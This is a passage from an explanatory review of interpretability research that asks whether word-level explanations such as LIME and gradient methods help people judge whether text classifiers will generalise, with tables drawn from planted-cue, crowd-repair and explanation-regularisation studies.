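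That last question matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a classifier. Singh's slides comment on an explanation from the better classifier, "It seems to be picking up on more reasonable things.. good!" The comparison is correct, but the cleaned classifier was still wrong about 31% of the web pages. A developer who expected it to stay near its held-out accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on those pages by almost 20 points.

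The researchers had removed many of the unsuitable features but perhaps not all, so leftover cues may account for part of that loss. If so, six explanations that most workers preferred were not enough to show how much damage those cues would do. Differences in vocabulary between websites and discussion groups may also have contributed to the loss, and no explanation of a post could have revealed them.

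Ribeiro and colleagues measured trust more directly in an experiment with images. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 people with a background in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten people trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The participants clearly understood the classifier better. But they never saw a good classifier, and explanations might have made them warier of that too, which could account for part of the fall in trust.

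### Removing words from the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could improve the original newsgroup classifier. Ten crowd workers each looked at ten posts, with ten scored words per post, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five more workers, which gave 50 classifiers, and another round gave 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

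After three rounds, the workers had removed an average of 200 words per classifier when submodular pick chose the posts, and 157 when the program chose them at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each finished classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. Accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3%, and rose further with submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart. The chart's scale in Singh's version stops at 80%, so the average after three rounds was at most 80%.

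Of the 200 words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. This agreement shows that the workers shared ideas about which words make sense, and applying those ideas improved accuracy on a source they had never seen. The improvement is a stronger result than the choice between two classifiers, because it shows that people's judgement of individual words can contain information about generalisation that the labelled posts lack.

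LIME's contribution is less clear. Someone who knows that header lines and surnames have nothing to do with faith could cross them off a plain list of frequent words, and the study had no group that did this. Singh's chart includes a classifier that the researchers cleaned without explanations, but they already knew the collection's faults. A fair comparison would give two groups of people new to the collection equal time, one with explanations and one with only the words and posts.

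Workers in the repair experiment were also not asked when a classifier was good enough to stop repairing and use, so the experiment did not test whether such judgements would match the classifier's accuracy on the web pages.

### Simulated users who recognise every bad cue

Replacing the people with a program makes it possible to test more classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with reviews of books and DVDs, using 1,600 reviews of each kind for training and 400 for testing. They added ten artificial words to the data. In the training and validation reviews, each artificial word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so its presence made one label twice as likely as the other. In the test reviews, each word appeared in 10% of both classes, so it did not help predict the label.

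The researchers then trained pairs of random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, until they had pairs whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation set but by at least five points on the test reviews. The validation set held 320 reviews, so each review was worth about 0.3 points. The two classifiers in a pair must therefore have had identical validation scores, and held-out accuracy could not distinguish them.

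The simulated user marked every artificial word that appeared in the explanations of a few validation reviews. It then used the scores to count the predictions that depended on the marked words, and chose the classifier with fewer of them. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the right choice most often, and its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

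An earlier simulation tested single predictions in a similar way. The researchers labelled a random quarter of all features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They then checked whether a simulated user who knew which features were untrustworthy could spot such predictions from the explanation. Across four types of classifier and two sets of reviews, the F1 for identifying trustworthy predictions was between 0.92 and 0.97 with LIME, and between 0.45 and 0.58 with the greedy method.

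Unlike real reviewers, these simulated users recognise every bad cue they see and never suspect a good one. In the experiment with pairs, the researchers changed only the artificial words between the validation and test reviews, so no real word came to indicate the opposite class and no other new vocabulary appeared. Two of the hardest steps in the argument from explanations to generalisation were therefore true by design. The simulations do test whether LIME reveals bad cues when a classifier depends on them, and whether a handful of texts is enough. The results on both points are encouraging. They don't measure how often a person could tell which words in a list of ordinary ones will stop being predictive on another website.

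### Switching off parts of a network

In Ribeiro and colleagues' repair task, people judged words in individual texts. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worried that corrections to single predictions can add up to a worse classifier overall, and asked people to judge the components of a neural network instead. They used convolutional networks, which scan a text for short patterns. Each network had 30 pattern detectors, which responded to sequences of two, three or four words.

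The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a value back through a network and divides it among the words that produced it. For each detector, they collected the phrases that activated it in the training texts and displayed them as a word cloud, with the strongest phrases in the largest type. Ten crowd workers then said which label the cloud fit, or that it could fit either. If the majority's answer differed from the label the network used the detector for, the researchers switched the detector off. They then retrained the final layer on the original training data. All scores are averages over three networks.

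A preliminary experiment checked whether workers could tell useful detectors from useless ones. The networks were trained on only 500 restaurant reviews so that some of their detectors would be poor. Switching off the ten detectors that workers rated highest lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten rated lowest instead raised it slightly, to 0.743. These are held-out scores, but they show that the workers' ratings partly reflected what the detectors contributed.

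The connection was weaker with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Switching off its ten top-rated detectors hardly changed the score on restaurant reviews (0.799 to 0.798), while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not describe these detectors accurately.

The main experiment measured accuracy on out-of-domain data. One set of networks was trained on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, without headers and footers, and tested on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Another set was trained on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and tested on reviews of other products.

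| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Held-out posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Held-out clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

On the newsgroup task, about 14 of the 30 detectors were switched off based on the workers' answers. Many of these had responded to people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The networks' scores fell by 0.025 on held-out posts and rose by 0.068 on web pages, the new source, which reduced the gap between the two scores from 0.122 to 0.029. This is the most favourable result for human inspection in any of these studies.

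The result was very different for the clothing reviews, whose training data had no obvious artefacts. The workers' answers switched off only six detectors. One of these responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in favourable reviews because parents write that their child loves the product. The improvements on music and mixed products were statistically significant but very small. On music reviews, the gap between the old source and the new one fell from 0.167 to 0.155 after the repair.

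The networks still scored 0.155 lower on music reviews when every remaining detector had passed inspection. Removing the suspect detectors recovered very little of the loss, so sensible word clouds did not mean that accuracy would carry over. The same networks lost far less on the mixed products. Because the inspection was the same in both cases, a developer could not have predicted from the workers' verdicts which drop would be larger. Testing the networks on a modest number of labelled music reviews would have revealed the problem.

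Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested whether inspection can remove gender bias. One task was to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Because most of the surgeons in the data were men and most of the nurses women, classifiers tend to mislabel female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers measured bias by adding the difference between the overall error rate and the rate on texts that mention men to the same difference for texts that mention women. They told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job. The workers' choices lowered the bias from 0.250 to 0.163 for one kind of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 for the other, while macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

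The same procedure increased bias on a collection of abusive and ordinary messages in which texts about women were often wrongly classed as abusive. The bias in false alarms rose from 0.232 to 0.303 after the workers made their choices. Many detectors had responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are hostile and also mention women. Most workers reasonably accepted such phrases as signs of abuse, so the detectors stayed on and the classifier kept associating women with abuse. A single annotator who switched off every detector with a gendered word, 18 out of 30 on average, reduced the bias but also lowered macro F1 by four points.

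This case complicates the idea that a person can sort cues into good and bad, because the phrase was a legitimate reason for the label and also carried a spurious cue. The annotator succeeded by following a rule about one known problem and ignoring whether the phrases made sense. A developer who had not thought about gender would have had no reason to apply that rule.

### Predicting and altering a classifier's output

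A reviewer presumably needs some understanding of how a classifier behaves on its old source to predict how it will behave on a new one. One common test of this understanding is whether people can predict the classifier's output on texts they have not seen. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier study by Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and found that none definitely helped people make such predictions for text. Participants in that study said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

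Arora and colleagues used classifiers that separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people get right about 60% of the time. A linear model classified 87.8% of the reviews correctly, and BERT 89.8%. The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group, in 90-minute sessions.

Participants worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice ones so that they would not forget what they had learned. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident in that answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a made-up complaint about a rude receptionist. They saw the classifier's new output after every edit. Most groups also saw highlighted words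 on the practice reviews, but no group saw them on the test reviews.

For BERT the results were as follows. The guesses cover practice and test reviews together, because participants always guessed before they saw an explanation.

| What participants saw during practice | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) | Predictions reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
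| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of the strongest words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations made people reliably better at guessing. Even for the linear model, whose weights fully describe how it works, people guessed correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them. In the editing task, results differed between methods. People who had practised with LIME did slightly worse at changing BERT's output than people who had seen no explanation, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were on the screen.

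The participants did use the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words. But LIME was not a very good guide to which words to change, because editing its top words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words that integrated gradients or the linear imitation highlighted.

An overview of the whole classifier helped participants most. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews and trained a linear model to copy its answers, which matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. They then showed participants the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each label, along with highlights based on its weights. Only this group had a clear advantage over the group without explanations on the test reviews. For a developer, this suggests that a table of a classifier's strongest words across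 thousands of texts is more useful than a close reading of ten explanations. Making such a table requires no labels.

The study by Arora and colleagues does not show that the newsgroup workers were merely lucky. Arora and colleagues did not measure accuracy on out-of-domain data, and predicting a classifier's answer is harder than noticing an odd word in a list. They also chose hotel reviews partly because people have few ideas of their own about what a fake review looks like. This made the study a clean test of whether explanations convey how a model works, but it removed the background knowledge that helped workers reject "Posting".

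But many text classifiers do tasks that people find difficult, and there the lack of background knowledge is an obstacle. In one of the study's examples, the highlights suggested that the classifier treated "My" and "family" as signs of a fake review. Arora and colleagues suggest a possible reason: fake reviews tend to mention outside circumstances instead of details about the hotel. This is plausible and may be true of the 1,600 reviews in the collection, but readers can't easily judge whether it also holds on another booking site, since people who classify reviews correctly only 60% of the time have little experience of what distinguishes fake ones.

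## Experiments with planted cues

Reviewers usually cannot check whether an explanation highlights the right words in an ordinary text, because nobody knows which words the network relied on. Researchers can get around this by planting a cue, an artificial feature in the training data that gives away the label. They confirm that the trained network uses the cue, then see whether an explanation method ranks it first. If the cue always determines the label, there is little doubt about what a correct explanation should highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues used a weaker version when they added artificial words to book and DVD reviews, because each word made one label only twice as likely as the other.

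### How to plant a cue in text

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three collections: sentences from film reviews (SST2), which average 20 tokens, or words and parts of words; full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB); and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on each collection. The cues consisted of tokens that did not occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and came in three types:

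- A single token: "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- A token in context: "#0" and "#1" indicate the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- An ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

Real cues can also involve several words. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies that found BERT classifiers trained on the IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither "3" nor "10" indicates the label by itself, and the words have to be close together and in the right order. A classifier that relies on such ratings could do well on held-out reviews and still misclassify reviews from a site with a four-point scale, where "3 out of 4" is favourable.

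To create a text with a cue, the researchers picked a text at random from the collection, inserted the special tokens at random positions, and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text said. These texts made each collection 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a network could not succeed by reacting to that token alone.

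They then tested each network on texts that all contained a cue, with labels that followed the cue. Every network labelled at least 99.7% of them correctly, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. Only the cue could have revealed the label in those texts, so the first group of networks must have learned it. Their accuracy on the original test sets was, on average, at most 0.6 points lower than that of the networks without a cue, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

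Bastings and colleagues measured the explanations in two ways. If the cue has *k* tokens, precision at *k* is the share of them that appear among the *k* highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the set *D* of test texts:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to see every token of the cue. If an explanation ranks one token of a two-token cue first and the other 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40. A perfect explanation of the same cue has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

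### Which methods found the cue

The table shows precision averaged over the three collections. Two of its rows use the same gradients. Each token's gradient is a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to a single score by taking its length (the square root of the sum of squares) in one row and its mean in the other. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding and adds up the results.

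| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
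| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(For integrated gradients, the BERT figures use a baseline of mask tokens and the LSTM figures a baseline of zeros. LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation and replaced words with an "unknown" token instead of deleting them.)

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Gradient length found nearly every cue in BERT but usually only one token of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but did poorly on those in BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have shortcut connections between them. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the methods' definitions, and it gives a developer using a third kind of network little basis for choosing a method.

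Some explanations ranked the cue near the bottom. For BERT on the short film-review sentences, gradient times input ranked the single token that decided the label 17th on average, in sentences of about 20 tokens. A reader of the top five words would usually have seen ordinary words from a film review, although the network's answer depended entirely on "#0" or "#1".

LIME was the most consistent method. It found nearly all the single tokens in both networks but had more trouble with pairs, especially in long texts. For BERT and the full film reviews, its precision on the token-in-context cue was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. LIME must therefore have put both tokens in the first two places in more than half of the reviews, while in the others the lower-ranked token came, on average, below 200th place. A reader who saw only one strange token might still investigate, but with a real cue such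 as "3 out of 10", the one visible word could be "out", which might not seem strange.

Some small choices within a method had large effects. Integrated gradients found 29% of the single-token cues in the short sentences given to BERT when the baseline was zeros, the usual choice for text, and 71% when it was mask tokens. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. For LIME, using 3,000 altered texts instead of 100 raised precision on single-token cues in the Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 1.00. The researchers could see which settings worked because they knew which cues they had planted. A developer who doesn't know the cue can tune a method this way only by planting one in a copy of the data and choosing the method that finds it, which requires guessing what kind of cue the real one is.

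These results also bear on the film review in which gradient length ranked "eastwood" highest while LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest. The classifier was a BERT model, and gradient length did best on BERT's planted cues, which is some reason to think the classifier did react to the name. But a length is never negative, so it does not show whether "eastwood" counted for or against the prediction. Someone reviewing the explanation needs to know this to judge whether the word makes sense as a reason.

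Bastings and colleagues trained each network once and chose cues that highlights can display. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. The scores in the table come from fairly favourable conditions because the cue was a visible token, always decided the label, and appeared in every text the researchers explained.

### Cues that occur in very few texts

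Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural and much rarer cue, actors' names in film reviews. Their classifier was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they asked to answer "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The two names together appeared in 0.3% of the training texts, about 75 of 24,862.

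That was enough to mislead the model. It correctly labelled 84.1% of positive reviews and 69.9% of negative ones with the original names in place, but only 54.3% and 33.4% when the researchers inserted the name that went with the opposite label. With the names in 1% of the training texts, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. In another test, each name was in only 0.1% of the training texts and went with its usual label 80% of the time. Accuracy on reviews with the misleading name still fell by four points.

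If the names are as rare in the held-out reviews as in the training data, a reviewer would need to read about 1,000 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing either name. A program could check every explanation, but it would have to flag a name that hardly ever occurs.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the cue worked inside the model. A few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, focused on the planted names and pushed the output towards a label. To confirm this, the researchers gave the model reviews with a neutral name and copied in only the activity that the planted name had caused along this route. This reproduced more than half of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. They then built a new explanation method that traces the output of such heads back to individual words. They report that it detects the planted names, and that switching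 off the heads removes much of the cue's effect and changes little else. But the method scores the words of one text at a time, so it can reveal an actor's name only in a review that contains it.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what explanations reveal when the reviewer does not know the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs rather than text. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

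They then compared the highlighted areas of images using a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons for each of four gradient-based methods:

- For a known cue, they compared the highlights of a dependent network, on images with the cue, with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue.
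- For an unknown cue, they compared the highlights of a dependent network and a sound one on images without the cue.
- For false alarms, they compared the highlights of the two networks on images with the cue.

Known cues were easy to find if they were visible. On the hand X-rays, explanations had a similarity to the ideal explanation of 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. The methods also produced false alarms. Across the three sets of images, explanations of networks that did not rely on the tag still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the explanation that marks only the tag.

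The comparison on images without the cue most closely resembles validating a classifier in practice. A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can look for images that have one, but one who hopes that sensible explanations will rule out all unsuitable cues does not know which cues to look for, and the available images may not contain them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown cues.

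Their numbers only partly support this conclusion. For the tag, one of the four methods, guided backpropagation, gave similar highlights for sound and dependent networks (similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75). The other three scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, so their highlights did differ. But that difference would not necessarily warn a developer, because two sound networks trained separately may also highlight different areas, and a developer normally has no sound copy to compare with. The dependent network's highlights would have to look wrong on their own to raise suspicion.

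The researchers tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged networks that classified dog breeds, and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been warned about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Dependent network, no warning | Dependent network, warning |
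|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw highlighted pixels gave the dependent network a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions. The highlights evidently lowered ratings, but not enough to count as rejecting the network. The only group that clearly rejected it had both a warning and explanations that scored named concepts, which someone has to think of and define in advance.

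Adebayo and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data. Results may be better with text, because a word is easier to recognise than a faint patch of pixels, and a program can list the highest-scoring words across thousands of texts. The workers who judged the newsgroup classifiers had no warning about message headers, and most still preferred the classifier without "Posting". But that cue was common, and the workers could compare two classifiers side by side.

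The basic problem remains that words absent from a text get no score. If a classifier uses ratings such as "3 out of 10" when they are present and the rest of the review when they are not, the explanation for a review without a rating will be sensible and correct, but it will not show what happens when a rating appears. Word scores also leave out length and word order, which are the text equivalents of the blurred background.

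The experiments with text also lack a test for false alarms. Bastings and colleagues trained networks on data without "#0", but used them only to check accuracy. They measured precision only on networks that had learned the cue, so a method that gave every strange token a high score would have done well. Several methods ranked the tokens low, so they don't all do this. But the near-perfect results of gradient length for BERT would be more convincing if the same method gave "#0" a low score in a network that did not use it.

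### Scores based on broken text

LIME and SHAP test a classifier by removing words, which creates texts unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* why this matters even if the classifier's outputs on such texts are recorded accurately. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends partly on the network's output when the mask token is the whole input. That token never appeared in this training, so the output depends largely on the network's random starting values and on technical settings. Part of each explanation therefore reflects those values and settings, although people expect it to reflect what the network learned from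 the data.

The way a program removes words also affects how much accuracy a classifier loses. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two collections, removed random words in five ways, and measured the loss of accuracy. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. Both methods removed the same words, so the difference was due to how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the network.

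They propose including texts with missing words in the training data. For each ordinary text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on normal test texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by making this kind of training part of its definition of faithfulness. An explanation counts as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of a change and the model's training covered changes of that kind. Most developers who run LIME on a finished classifier do not meet this condition.

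The problem also affects the usual test of faithfulness, which deletes the top-scoring words. Hase and colleagues found that scores on this test changed by up to 24 points when they trained the networks on texts with missing words. They also compared how well LIME and a random search could find a small set of words that preserved the classifier's confidence. The random search, which tried random sets of words and kept the best, did better in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The comparison favours the random search, because it chooses words by the same measure used to score the results, but it shows that LIME often missed small sets of words that were enough to produce the prediction.

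Researchers have used the same kind of test on much larger language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces a method that traces influence through a model's intermediate reasoning, and tests it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The method beat the simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by an average of 11%. The comparisons rest on the assumption that removing important inputs should make the original answer less probable. They do not involve a planted cue, so they don't show whether the method would expose one in a classifier built from such a model.

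Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a network to predict long hospital stays from discharge summaries. They wrote a short note about a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and had LIME produce 500 altered versions. The network gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One of these had lost most of its verbs and ended in stray punctuation and the word "nitroglycerin". A high probability for such a text isn't necessarily a mistake, because words like "chronic" are still there. But LIME builds its explanation from hundreds of these outputs, and the network had no training that would make its responses to fragments meaningful.

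In real summaries, the ten highest-scoring words often included "no", "and", numbers and underscores. After Miok and colleagues filtered these out, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood" and "ureteral", which look like good medical reasons. Filtering makes a list easier to read, but developers should not filter a list they use to validate a classifier, because filtering can delete the evidence of a cue and makes almost any classifier look more sensible than it is.

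Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, tried to keep every altered text fluent. Their program uses a large language model to replace words instead of deleting them, which would turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". It makes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the label and half meant to reverse it. The researchers compared the resulting scores with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and a random order would score 0.5.

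| Task | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

LIME did worst on grammar, the task least suited to word deletion. Removing words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves it ungrammatical, so the classifier's prediction hardly changes.

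This tests plausibility, not faithfulness, and the difference could be important here. The language model is given the target label, and the program deliberately masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the language model's associations between words and labels rather than the classifier's. If a classifier relied on "#0" or an actor's name, Mihaila and colleagues' method might not rank it first. They tested the method on 150 texts that BERT had classified correctly, none of which had a planted cue.

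### Different scores from the same classifier

Retraining a classifier can change its explanations, but so can rerunning LIME on the same text and classifier, because LIME removes words at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this run-to-run variation on tabular data. The study also replaced a numerical feature with a small number of ranges, as when exact ages become age groups. With five or more ranges, this changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME on identical data did. SHAP's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times less from run to run than LIME's.

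The instability mostly affected the size of the scores, and the most important feature usually stayed the same. If that is also true of text, a dominant cue like "#0" should appear again in a second run, and a reviewer should be more cautious about words further down the list. Using more altered texts reduces the randomness, which probably explains part of LIME's improvement when Bastings and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 1,000. A developer can check for this instability with little effort by running the explanation several times, and can ignore words that appear in only some of the runs. But a stable list can still be wrong, as with several gradient methods, which involve no random sampling yet reliably ranked BERT's planted tokens low.

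### Scores that follow what stands out

A more serious possibility is that some scores depend mainly on the input and only slightly on what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with three training sets of cat and dog photographs. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the watermark helped to predict the label. The second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

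The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their score for telling cats from dogs, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 on photographs like those in the training set to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The scores of networks trained on the other two sets fell much less when the researchers changed the test photographs. An explanation method that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more weight for the first group of networks.

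None of the five methods distinguished, to any useful extent, watermarks that had been informative in training from those that had not. On photographs with a watermark, all five gave the marked area about twice the average importance in both cases. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance. Among networks that had seen watermarks in training, whether the watermark had helped to predict the label explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar pictures. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods gave the marked area less importance than before, although the photographs were the same.

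Some of the importance in the second group could be legitimate, because a network may need to detect a watermark to ignore it. That can't explain why networks that had never seen a watermark gave it even more weight. Clark and colleagues conclude that earlier successes, in which researchers found a watermark in an explanation and then confirmed that the network used it, may have been partly luck, because the methods would have highlighted the watermark whether or not the network used it. They tested one type of image network with each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better.

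The way some methods calculate word scores suggests a possible counterpart to brightness and edges in images. Integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply a gradient by the distance between a word's embedding and a baseline. A word whose embedding is far from the baseline can therefore get a large score even if the network is no more sensitive to it than to other words. Two of the methods that Clark and colleagues tested were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which also produced the word clouds for the newsgroup and clothing-review networks. In those networks, switching off parts and measuring accuracy again gave independent evidence that the explanations contained useful information. To get such evidence, a developer who has only read a list of highlighted words would need to change the words and see whether the predictions change.

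## Studies of whether plausible explanations go with better accuracy on new data

The strong claim is that sensible explanations justify expecting a classifier to generalise. One way to test it is to train some classifiers to have sensible explanations and others in the ordinary way, then compare the two groups' accuracy on out-of-domain data.

### Rewarding a classifier for using the right words

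Researchers call this kind of training explanation regularisation. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the true labels. Explanation regularisation adds a second loss, which measures how far its word scores are from human rationales:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Suppose an annotator marked two words, "delightful" and "moving", in a ten-word review. The target is then 0.5 for each of these words and zero for the other eight. A classifier that gives every word a score of 0.1 is off by 0.4 on two words and by 0.1 on eight, an average error of 0.16. Training reduces this error together with the classification loss, and λ sets the error's weight. Only training uses the rationales, and afterwards the classifier takes only the text as input.

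In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews. They combined three ways of scoring words with six ways of measuring how far the scores were from the rationales, which gave 18 versions. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and three of the versions, averaged over three runs.

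| Training | Held-out sentences | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention scores, average error | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Gradient times input, order only | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Scores from a trained extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% |

The four held-out scores are within a point of each other, but accuracy on long film reviews ranges from 74.7% to 96.2%. Fourteen of the 18 versions beat ordinary training on those reviews. Joshi, Chan and colleagues conclude that explanation regularisation has little effect on held-out accuracy but can greatly improve accuracy on new data.

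The gains are uncertain because the three runs with ordinary training varied a lot on long film reviews, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so one bad run could have pulled their average down. The best version also depends on the task, and a developer could not have identified it from held-out scores. The "order only" version, which requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones, lowered accuracy on all three new collections of reviews. But it gave the best result when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with an F1 of 55.3 on a new collection against 46.2 for ordinary training.

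Careful annotation mattered less than one might expect. Joshi, Chan and colleagues replaced the annotators' marks with general dictionaries of sentiment words, so that training rewarded reliance on any word in the dictionaries. One of the better versions reached 95.8% accuracy on long film reviews with the dictionaries and 95.5% with the annotators' marks. The dictionaries did worse than the marks on artificial sentences that each test one skill, such as handling negation. Only one of the six dictionary versions beat ordinary training on these sentences, compared with three of the six corresponding versions that used annotators' marks.

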